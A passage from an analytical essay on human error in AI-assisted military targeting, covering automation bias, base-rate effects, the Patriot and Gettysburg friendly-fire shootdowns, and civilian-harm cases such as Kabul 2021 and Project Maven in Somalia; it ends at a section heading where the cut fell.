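One remedy is to have analysts record their own label before they see the software's. They would also need to review some vehicles that the software did not flag, because otherwise a picture's presence in the queue would reveal the software's answer.

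### When most of the people are enemies

How people handle a doubtful case also depends on the cases they saw before it. Wilson, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task*, gave participants guns that emitted infrared light and had them confront research assistants acting as friends or foes. Seven people took part in the first experiment, with three proportions of foes, and 13 in the second, with two. When foes were more common, participants shot them faster but also shot more friends. The people who fired fastest were the most likely to hit a friend.

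William Helton and his colleagues explain this as a failure to stop. Someone who has fired at nearly every figure starts to fire before they have finished judging the next one, and may recognise a friend too late to stop. The samples were very small, but the result fits many computer experiments in which people press a key for almost every item and must hold back on a rare one.

Practice at cancelling an action seems to help people avoid shooting civilians. *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment* (Biggs, Cain and Mitroff, 2015) found that the participants who shot the most civilians were the worst at cancelling an action they had already begun. General impulsiveness did not predict how many civilians they shot. Training in cancelling actions then reduced the number of civilians shot. The study used a simulator, so it isn't evidence that the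 benefit would last for months in the field.

The people in both experiments held a weapon and had very little time. An analyst who clicks "approve" on 300 mostly correct targets might form a similar habit, but neither experiment tested that.

### When targets are rare

People searching pictures for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people look for tools among overlapping objects on a screen. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when one picture in 100 did, partly because they gave up looking sooner.

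Fleck and Mitroff (2007) replied in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that many of these misses were slips of the finger. Letting people correct their last answer removed most of the effect in their experiment. Wolfe and colleagues then tried harder pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage, and letting people correct their answers did not solve the problem. People had become less willing to report a target. Short runs of pictures with many targets and feedback on each answer made them more willing again. The size of the effect for a weapon therefore probably depends on how hard the pictures are, and drone pictures are often hard.

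An observer who expects a target and can't find one may make the opposite error and raise a false alarm. Silk (1995), in *A Model of False Alarms in Target Acquisition by Human Observers*, analysed US Army tests for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. In one test, 36 observers searched infrared images for military vehicles. About 85 per cent of the images contained exactly one vehicle, and the observers learned to expect one.

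Part of this test used ten backgrounds, each in seven versions. One version showed the vehicle as the camera had recorded it. In the other six, technicians had altered the vehicle to look less like a vehicle. Observers marked something harmless more often as the vehicle became harder to find, even though the background was identical. Silk thought the only plausible explanation was that people responded differently to the same background depending on whether they had already found a target.

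An earlier test used photographs of scale models, most of which showed three to seven vehicles. Observers almost always found a real target, and the amount of clutter predicted false alarms well. That relationship did not hold in the later test, and Silk concluded that the observer's state of mind affected false alarms much more than clutter did. The comparison between the two tests is less reliable than the comparison within the ten backgrounds, because the tests used different kinds of pictures.

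Silk doubted that soldiers would behave this way in the field, where finding one enemy vehicle usually suggests that others are near. But an analyst whose commander insists there is a launcher somewhere in the district is in much the same position as the test subjects.

Observers in the scale-model tests also varied far more in how much evidence they wanted before marking a target than in how well they could tell targets from background. Two equally skilled analysts could therefore approve very different lists of targets.

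### When most warnings are false

People who hear many false alarms respond to fewer alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. For about nine in ten students, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were true.

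This could ruin a detector of protected objects. In the earlier example, the sensitive setting caught 9 of 10 wrongful strikes, but only 15 per cent of its warnings were correct. If operators heeded 15 per cent of the warnings at random, they would stop, on average, between one and two of the 10 wrongful strikes.

Frequent false alarms don't always make people ignore warnings. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined nearly 500 warnings that working controllers received about aircraft getting too close to each other. Almost half were false, yet controllers at centres with more false warnings were no more likely to ignore a warning. Controllers can see on the radar screen why a warning went off, which may explain why they responded differently from the students, who had little information besides the alarm. People should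 therefore be less likely to ignore a warning that highlights the suspected ambulance in the picture than one that only turns on a red light.

### Why the errors go in opposite directions

Frequent targets make people fire too readily, rare targets make them miss the ones that appear, and false alarms make them stop responding to alarms. In each case people are adjusting to what they have come to expect. The adjustment is often sensible, since Bayes' rule requires stronger evidence to declare a target when targets are rarer. It causes errors when people formed the expectation in a different setting from the one they are in.

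Suppose an analyst has spent a month reviewing flags from open roads, where only 4.5 per cent are correct, and then moves to the depot, where 71 per cent are. The analyst sees a detail that is three times as common on launchers as on other vehicles. Starting from the old odds of 1 to 21, the analyst would put the chance of a launcher at about 13 per cent, when it is actually 88 per cent.

Analysts who are used to mostly correct proposals may keep trusting them after their accuracy falls, which is more dangerous than the reverse mistake. Suppose nine in ten proposed targets have been correct, and a commander then lowers the threshold so that only half are. The analyst notices a feature that is three times as common on civilian vehicles as on targets. An analyst who still assumes the old odds would think the vehicle 75 per cent likely to be a target, when the probability is now only 25 per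 cent. Telling reviewers whenever the threshold or the search area changes would take almost no effort.

The failure to stop in the shooting experiments is different, because someone can have the right odds in mind and still pull the trigger. More time, or a separate step between aiming and firing, might prevent that, but more information would not.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on software's advice more than its accuracy justifies. It leads people to overlook problems that the software did not report and to follow advice that other evidence in front of them contradicts.

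In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared students using a simple flight simulator with and without a usually reliable computer aid. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time. Students without it responded correctly to 97 per cent of the same events. Many students with the aid also followed wrong advice from it when their instruments contradicted that advice.

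A later experiment by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, came closer to targeting. People briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one image and decide whether to launch a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision more than half the time, which made them considerably less accurate. Because the advice was random, any reliance on it was too much. But the participants were not trained operators, and they had only a fading memory of the image to weigh against the robot's advice.

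Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among people with more knowledge and experience. A short briefing could therefore do harm if it gives operators confidence in the software without teaching them how it fails. The survey compared different people, so it doesn't establish that teaching someone more would reduce their bias.

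### The Patriot Vigilance project

After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how operators could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". To look for an answer, an Army Research Laboratory team led by the psychologist John Hawley read the inquiry records, interviewed staff and watched crews train in 2004.

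The crews did what the Army had taught them to do, and Hawley traces the problem to decisions that others had made years earlier. Designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without checking whether people could do it. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training and procedures didn't reflect this. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question". Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army put inexperienced people in key posts.

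After the first shootdown, commanders tried to add a human check. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), they left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing would fire until someone made a launcher ready. When a false missile track appeared, the officer in charge at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the officer meant only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and its missile hit the F/A-18.

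Hawley's account differs from the press summary of the military inquiry, in which the command centre ordered the launch. If Hawley is right, the officer did not know that their decision was the last one a human would make.

The team recommended that soldiers make the final decision to fire and that the Army train more expert crews. The Army accepted that the software can be wrong, increased oversight of decisions to fire, and began training crews on incidents like those of 2003. Trainees now learn to question the software's classifications. But as of 2017 their training was not much longer than before, and Hawley had come to think that it is often unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

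This is a single case that the team reconstructed afterward, so it cannot show how much each cause contributed. But Hawley had warned about automatic mode in 1992, so the diagnosis was not just hindsight.

### Approval at machine speed

Witnesses raised the same doubts on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives. They said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions.

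In a joint statement from June, more than 200 rights groups and advocates said that keeping a "human in the loop" cannot prevent the lethal consequences of AI-accelerated targeting, according to CounterVortex's *Rights groups call to end AI in warfare*. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that automation bias and short decision times turn supervision into "rubber-stamping".

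The time available for each decision depends partly on staffing. If software proposes 200 targets an hour and a careful review takes three minutes, the work needs ten analysts. Two analysts would have 36 seconds for each target. At the reported rate of about 340 strikes a day in the Iran campaign, ten reviewers each working an eight-hour shift would have about 14 minutes per strike. That would be enough for a real check in many cases, but not when a review requires watching a building for hours. In air defence, adding reviewers does not give anyone more time before a missile lands.

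The Pentagon argues that software makes people better able to judge. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Stanley (2026) described Maven as tools that "amplify human judgment" and said that AI had cut the time to coordinate targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. If the software saves that time on paperwork, reviewers could spend some of it on checking. But the figure doesn't measure how many mistakes the reviewers caught.

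Experiments provide better support for trained review. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing what the software had failed to report. Adding a second person did not reduce either error. Such training might therefore help a reviewer reject a bus that the software has labelled as a launcher, but would be less likely to help them notice an unreported ambulance beside a real launcher.

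Some proposals in Congress try to specify what a real review requires. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asks for a rule requiring a human to approve each target with enough time and information for "genuine judgment". A bipartisan House bill introduced in July would also require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

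The requirement for a second source is the more useful idea, because it addresses errors that a reviewer would share with the software. It works only if the sources are independent. Checking an old database entry, for example, does not involve AI, but the software may have relied on the same entry.

An army could measure how often reviewers approve without judging, which neither proposal would do, by slipping known non-targets into the review queue and blocking any strike on them. Airports similarly slip images of fake weapons into the X-rays their screeners examine. If reviewers approved 30 of 100 such cases, their approval would multiply the odds that a proposed target was real by at most about 3.3.

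## What the friendly-fire record shows

Armed forces keep better records of friendly fire than of any other wrongful engagement, because the shooter and the victim are on the same side. An air force knows how many jets it sent up and how many came back, and it can question both crews. After the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet in December 2024, the Navy's 152-page investigation report drew on accounts from the ship and from the airmen it had fired at.

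Even these records miss many cases. In November 1758 two British detachments, one under George Washington, fired on each other in fog, killing between 13 and 40 men. Washington's reports the next day did not explain how the men died, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress. Two centuries later, American casualty forms still did not list friendly fire as a cause, and the military filed such cases in Vietnam under "misadventure" or "accidental self-destruction".

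### Shares of casualties

Military writers long assumed that friendly fire caused about 2 per cent of casualties. The Office of Technology Assessment found a much higher share wherever somebody had examined the casualties closely. In the Second World War, for example, an army doctor named James Hopkins recorded the cause of every wound in his battalion and interviewed the wounded. All but the last two rows of the table use the US Army's narrow definition of friendly fire, which excludes pure accidents. The Gulf War figures use a broader count that includes some accidents, such as casualties from faulty missiles. The 2003 figure comes from CNA (2018), which does not state its definition.

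| Casualties examined | Share of deaths | Share of all casualties |
|---|---|---|
| One battalion, New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 13 per cent | 14 per cent |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 15 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Bougainville, 91 deaths with autopsies | 24 per cent | – |
| Parts of five divisions, Vietnam, 1967–69 | 10 per cent | 11 per cent |
| All US forces, Gulf War, 1991 | 24 per cent | 17 per cent |
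| US forces, major combat in Iraq, 2003 | – | 17 per cent |

The older surveys cover only a few units, mostly in jungle, so they can't establish a rate for whole wars. They suggest that closer examination finds more friendly fire, since it accounted for a higher share of the deaths at Bougainville among the bodies that doctors autopsied. The Vietnam figures count only wounds from four types of weapon that almost certainly belonged to American or allied troops, so they probably leave out some cases.

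Physical evidence has exposed other cases. After a night battle off Guadalcanal in 1942, the crew of the cruiser Atlanta found 19 hits from shells containing green dye, the colour another American cruiser used to mark its splashes. In 1991 American tanks fired depleted-uranium rounds, which left a detectable trace on whatever they hit. Part of the apparent rise in friendly fire in the Gulf War therefore came from better detection.

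The small number of deaths from enemy fire explains much of the rest. Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in that war. If there had been 1,130 other deaths instead of 113, the friendly-fire share would have been 3 per cent instead of 24, even though American gunners would have made the same mistakes.

### The missing denominator

The share of casualties caused by friendly fire does not show how often troops fire on the friendly forces they encounter. Calculating that error rate would also require a count of the friendly forces they saw and did not fire on, which hardly anyone keeps.

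Some analysts compare the 35 American friendly-fire deaths with the 20,000 or more enemy soldiers killed, which makes friendly fire look like a small problem, at less than 0.2 per cent. That comparison is useful for judging which side is wearing the other down, but it does not measure a tank crew's risk of being hit by the Americans behind it.

The US Army's National Training Center in California is a rare source of data on shots as well as mistakes. Troops there fight mock battles with lasers attached to their guns, and sensors record who hit whom. Artillery is simulated by other means. About 3.6 per cent of artillery missions hit friendly forces. Only about a third of missions hit anything, so roughly one in ten of those that hit something hit friendly forces.

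The centre also records where vehicles are, so the Army could in principle count how often a gunner had a friendly vehicle in view and held fire. But a mock battle is a limited guide to a real one. At least 1 per cent of the vehicles that the visiting troops lost to simulated fire were hit by their own side's direct fire, far below the Gulf War share. This is probably partly because the centre's resident "enemy" is very good and inflicts heavy losses, which lowers the share caused by friendly fire.

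Better target recognition would address only some of these mistakes. The Army attributed 26 per cent of 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam mainly to misidentification, and 45 per cent to poor coordination. In a RAND study of 18 cases at the training centre, half the shooters could have avoided the error if they had known where a neighbouring unit was. Only a sixth of the cases required a device to tell friend from foe.

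Such a device could prevent more incidents than these percentages imply, because most incidents involve a chain of mistakes and fixing any one of them may be enough. In one computer simulation, friendly fire disappeared if troops had either perfect knowledge of each other's positions or perfect identification.

### How identification friend-or-foe works

Identification friend-or-foe (IFF) is a coded radio exchange between a force with a weapon and an object it has detected. For aircraft, it works as follows:

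1. A ship, aircraft or missile battery sends an encrypted query towards the object.
2. If the object is a friendly aircraft with a working transponder, the transponder checks that the query is genuine. This prevents an enemy from using false queries to make friendly aircraft reveal themselves.
3. The transponder sends an encrypted reply on a different frequency.
4. The equipment that sent the query checks the reply and matches it to the right radar track, which the operator's screen then marks as friendly.

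A valid reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query proves that the aircraft is a friend, provided the enemy has not obtained the codes and the equipment has matched the reply to the right track. A missing reply does not establish whether the object is friendly, neutral or hostile. A friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with old codes, or the fault may lie with the ship that sent the query. The object may also be a neutral aircraft or a missile with no transponder.

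IFF therefore sorts objects into "friend" and "unknown", and "unknown" is an abstention. Recognising an enemy requires other evidence, such as its radar transmissions or the way its engine blades alter a radar echo. Even this evidence can mislead when both sides have the same equipment. In 1991 Iraq flew the same French-made aircraft as France, which was fighting on the American side.

Silence can still be useful evidence if the equipment works. Suppose a ship's radar shows ten objects, eight of them friendly jets and two of them missiles. Missiles never reply to an IFF query, and one friendly jet in 100 fails to. An object that stays silent then has a 96 per cent chance of being a missile. But if the ship's IFF equipment is broken, all ten objects are silent, and each has only a 20 per cent chance of being a missile. A crew that allowed for a one-in-ten chance of broken equipment would put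 the chance that a silent object is a missile at about 70 per cent.

A rule that treats silence as hostile turns the abstention into a decision to fire. Whether that is sensible depends on what the force is protecting. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the Navy assumed in wartime that an aircraft approaching a carrier was hostile unless it could show that it was friendly or at least harmless, because a single attacker that got through could disable the carrier. Fighters defending a large area made the opposite assumption, because other defences behind them could stop an intruder they let pass.

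The base rate of friendly aircraft also matters. When American forces control the sky, most unidentified aircraft are likely to be friendly, and the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that an aircraft's failure to answer an identification query would probably not justify firing on it in those conditions.

### The Gettysburg, December 2024

The Gettysburg was helping to defend the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. On the night of 21–22 December, after American jets attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. The Gettysburg fired one missile at each of two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit it, and the second missile passed just behind the other jet. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

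Several safeguards had failed together. The ship's IFF system and Link 16, the network through which ships and jets share their positions, had both been faulty for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and that the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had just taken over in the ship's combat centre and did not know about the IFF fault. The returning jets appeared on the centre's screens as unknown.

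The crew also mistakenly believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, which may have mattered as much as the broken equipment. That belief implied that any unknown object in the air was not friendly, and the crew went on to identify the jets as cruise missiles.

A human made the decision to fire. The investigators held the captain responsible and called the decision "wrong when measured against the totality of information available". They found other data that should have identified the jets as friendly. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer supervising the battle did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

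Software contributed too. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault existed "across the board", not only on cruisers, so other crews could also have received no IFF reply from a friendly aircraft. By the time the report came out, the Navy had spent more than $55 million fixing faults in these ships' combat system. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, weak cross-checking on the cruiser and poor cohesion as causes, and does not mention the equipment.

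None of these accounts gives a full count of what was in the air. The friendly aircraft included jets returning from the raid, others reassigned to defend the ships, a helicopter and a radar plane. The hostile targets were several drones and cruise missiles. The ship fired two missiles at friendly aircraft, but calculating an error rate would also require a count of the friendly aircraft it tracked and did not fire at.

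### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

Much less is known about the loss of three American F-15Es, which were shot down over Kuwait early on 2 March 2026, local time, during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026), U.S. Central Command attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and said that Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time. Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

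Later press reports suggested that a fighter shot down the F-15Es, not the ground-based missile batteries that "air defences" implies. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relays an account in which one Kuwaiti jet, responding to Iranian drones, fired three missiles. Central Command had not confirmed this when the reports appeared. If the account is right, a pilot probably made the decision to fire. The reports do not establish why the identification failed, whether the F-15Es answered an IFF query or how much the pilot relied on automation.

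The three losses may also have come from one mistake. Pilots often assume that aircraft flying in formation with an enemy are enemies too, which the Office of Technology Assessment calls "guilt by association". If the Kuwaiti pilot reasoned this way, he made one wrong identification, and counting three independent errors would exaggerate how often such identifications fail.

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected safely. Slayton (2026) reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". An unnamed American official confirmed to the Associated Press that American forces had fired on the jet, but it was unclear whether they hit it. Iranian drones and missiles had earlier threatened ships and American forces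 in the area. The military's investigation is still open, and it has not said how many aircraft were present, how the identification went wrong or what part automation played.

Two days later the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting" for cases in which friendly units engage American or allied forces (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). In ordinary English the new phrase would also cover a strike on a school, but the Pentagon's definition does not. Anyone comparing figures over time will have to check which events the label includes, as with "misadventure" in Vietnam.

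Five aircraft were lost in the three incidents, but all nine crew members survived. A statistic based on deaths, like the 24 per cent from the Gulf War, would leave out all three incidents.

### When caution costs lives

Stricter identification rules can reduce friendly fire and still increase total losses, because troops who wait too long give the enemy time to shoot. The Office of Technology Assessment draws a curve in which total casualties fall as the rules tighten, reach a minimum and then rise. The curve is an illustration, not a plot of data, so it can't show where the actual minimum lies.

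The historical evidence consists mostly of individual cases. In a night battle off Cape Esperance in 1942, an American admiral feared that his ships were hitting each other. He ordered them to stop firing and switch on their recognition lights. The pause lasted four minutes, in a battle where one cruiser had fired 80 heavy shells in the first two minutes. The lights also showed the Japanese where the ships were and that they were American.

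Extra checks can take time without preventing the mistake. In another night battle, the captain of the cruiser Montpelier was unsure of a target and deliberately missed with the first salvo. He listened to the radio for two minutes, heard no complaint and fired to hit. The target was an American destroyer, whose radio calls stopped the attack before it did any damage.

An enemy can also exploit caution. In January 1945, German tanks near Osheim timed their fire to coincide with an American barrage. The Americans thought their own shells were falling short and stopped the barrage. Their division later ordered its artillery to finish planned barrages whatever the forward troops reported. That order may have caused more friendly fire.

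Some infantry officers openly accepted friendly-fire casualties in order to reduce total casualties. One who served in Vietnam said he would tolerate up to 5 per cent casualties from his own artillery during an assault. He reasoned that the enemy would then inflict another 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if the artillery stopped early. These figures were his rule of thumb, not measurements.

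The Gulf War provides evidence both for and against strict limits on firing. Commanders kept Patriot batteries from firing at aircraft, and no American ground unit shot down a friendly aircraft, even though many strayed into the Army's air-defence areas. Patriot also contributed almost nothing to defence against aircraft, but this mattered little because the coalition controlled the sky. Some people alleged that strict identification rules had let an Iraqi fighter escape and later shoot down a Navy jet. In 1992 the Pentagon was uncertain what had downed the jet, but thought a surface-to-air missile more likely.

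In the ground fighting of 1991, many of the Americans who fired on their own side were in no immediate danger and could have taken longer to decide. Stricter rules would probably have done little harm in those engagements, although slowing every battle might have let Iraqi forces escape encirclement. A ship with a cruise missile approaching has much less time to wait. These cases establish that caution can do harm, but nobody has counted the losses it caused in a way that can be compared with the friendly fire it prevented.

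Troops with better information face a less severe trade-off between avoiding friendly fire and shooting quickly at the enemy. In 1993 American tanks costing millions of dollars still had no compasses, and the Army was only beginning to fit them with radio navigation. A crew that knows where it is can avoid straying into another unit's line of fire without waiting longer to shoot at the enemy.

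## What the civilian-harm record shows

Air strikes kill civilians in two ways. In a misidentification, the attacker mistakes a civilian, or a civilian car or building, for an enemy target and aims at it. In other cases, the attacker aims at a real target and kills civilians nearby. Only misidentification is a recognition error, so even with a perfect classifier, a missile that hits a real launcher can still kill the family next door.

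The safeguards differ too. To protect bystanders, planners estimate how many people are near the target and may choose a smaller bomb or a time when fewer people are around. This estimate doesn't help when the target has been misidentified, because the planners have counted the civilians at the aim point as enemies. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that a precision-guided weapon does not protect civilians whom the attacker has mistaken for the target.

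### How much of the harm is misidentification

CNA, which published the study, developed its method by studying friendly fire. When the Iraq war began in 2003, CNA analysts reconstructed friendly-fire incidents from investigation reports, data recorded by the weapons and press coverage. One incident also harmed civilians, because a pilot had matched a threat report to the wrong place. From 2009, CNA analysts used the same approach to study civilian casualties in Afghanistan, combining operational records with press and civil-society reports where available.

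In December 2021, the New York Times reporter Azmat Khan published an analysis of more than 1,300 confidential military assessments of reported civilian casualties, mostly from the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The newspaper also visited scores of the strike sites and interviewed survivors.

| Incidents | Who judged the cause | Share involving misidentification |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | CNA analysts | About half |
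| Iraq and Syria, assessed cases | The US military | 4 per cent |
| Iraq and Syria, sites visited | The New York Times | 17 per cent |

In most of the remaining incidents, the attacker identified the target correctly but harmed people nearby, often because nobody had noticed them.

The Afghan figure is not directly comparable with the other two. Many Afghan incidents involved ground troops who had to judge quickly whether an approaching person was a threat. Much of the bombing in Iraq and Syria hit buildings in crowded cities, where a correctly chosen building could have families inside. The gap between 4 and 17 per cent is more informative because both figures come from the same air war. The Times did not choose its sites at random, so selection may explain part of the gap.

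At the sites the Times visited, misidentifications accounted for 17 per cent of incidents but nearly a third of the dead and injured. The average misidentification therefore harmed more than twice as many people as the average incident of another kind. One would expect this if planners take no precautions for people they believe to be enemies.

### Why the counts are too low

A military is unlikely to discover its own misidentifications, because the crew believes the people it killed were legitimate targets. Suppose 20 strikes harm civilians, half through misidentification and half through harm to bystanders. If investigators discover two of the misidentifications and six of the bystander cases, they will report eight harmful strikes instead of 20 and attribute a quarter of them to misidentification instead of half.

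The force that carried out a strike usually decides whether an allegation of civilian harm is credible. International forces in Afghanistan began tracking civilian harm in late 2008. Lewis and Ilachinski write that the original aim was to counter outside allegations. CNA later had to correct entries in the database, but the data were still useful. After CNA's 2009 analysis, commanders changed their rules for air strikes and checkpoints, and civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year.

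Independent monitors such as the British organisation Airwars collect local news, social-media posts and relatives' accounts, so they learn of deaths that military investigators never hear about. But they cannot see classified strike logs, so they may attribute another country's strike to the United States or count a fighter as a civilian. The military can make the opposite mistake and count a civilian as a fighter. An official total therefore counts the deaths that a military accepts it caused, while an independent total counts those that local sources attribute to it.

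Military and independent records of civilian harm sometimes agree. In a report that Congress required, the Pentagon accepted that two American strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Airwars had already documented that campaign strike by strike.

*US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command has acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia this year but no longer publishes casualty estimates or assessments of civilian harm there. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the work of the civilian-harm staff whom the Pentagon cut in 2025 included mapping where civilians were before an attack. Losing these staff probably increases civilian harm and reduces the number of confirmed cases.

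### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021 an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a family's courtyard in Kabul. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans, and American commanders expected another attack.

Intelligence reports had mentioned a white Corolla. Drone crews followed one for about eight hours as the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, made stops and loaded containers of water, which analysts mistook for explosives. The military first described the strike as a success that had killed an Islamic State operative. It admitted the mistake on 17 September, after reporters traced Ahmadi's day. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed errors in execution combined with confirmation bias and poor communication.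 He also found that the video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch.

Eight hours of watching can produce false confidence if every act seems to confirm the same suspicion. In an invented example, one car in 10,000 carries a bomb, and one in ten matches the suspect's description, a white Corolla. A match raises the chance of a bomb from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Analysts then see ten ordinary acts, such as a stop or the loading of a container, and judge each to be twice as likely if the driver is a bomber. That multiplies the odds by 1,024 and raises the apparent chance of a bomb to about 50%. If aid workers do these things just as often as bombers, the right multiplier is one, and the chance is still 1 in 1,000.

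A stricter threshold might not have saved the family. If a second bomb would have killed 180 people and a wrongful strike would kill ten, the cost formula permits firing at a probability of only about 5 per cent. The military's standard, reasonable certainty, is much stricter, and the people involved believed they had met it because their estimate of the probability was too high.

### The vehicle at Barisha, 2019

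A case from Syria gives more direct evidence about software. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most American sensors were pointed at the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, reports that Project Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack.

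The vehicle was about 300 metres from the raid. A man in it named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. He lost his right arm, and both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly identified a vehicle, and the error came when someone inferred that a vehicle near the raid was hostile. Even a perfectly calibrated score of 99.9 per cent for "vehicle" would be no evidence about who was inside.

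The case also shows a side effect of better detection. Software that finds more objects gives people more decisions about what to attack, and if the commander judges hostility no better than before, some of the extra decisions will be mistakes. Detecting the car could also have protected the men if it had prompted someone to find out who they were. Shabibi's account doesn't establish how much time the commander had or what else the commander knew.

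### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars compared American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived there in December 2017, to try to look beyond single cases. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures in a summary of The Intercept's version of the investigation.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
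|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths tripled mainly because there were more strikes. Strikes in the first period killed an average of 0.39 civilians each, and at that rate 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a rise in deaths per strike, from 0.39 to 0.52.

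The rise in the share of harmful strikes, from about nine of 64 (one in seven) to about 31 of 153 (one in five), may be due to chance. With numbers this small, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 17. The counts are also minimums, and some of the alleged strikes may not have been American.

The change in strike rules is a strong rival explanation. Shortly before Maven arrived, Donald Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The military also used private contractors more. A lower threshold would probably produce more strikes and more harm per strike, which is the pattern in the table.

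Maven could have had the same effects. It was meant to find more targets faster. Bot Mutiny, citing Katrina Manson's book, reports that the detection accuracy of its early models was below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain and at times below 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. This suggests that the military was less careful there, with or without the software.

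The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The data are therefore not evidence that Maven caused the additional deaths, and they don't support the claim that it made strikes safer either. Sorting the deaths by cause would help, because faulty recognition would be an unlikely explanation if only bystander deaths had risen.

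### The school at Minab, February 2026

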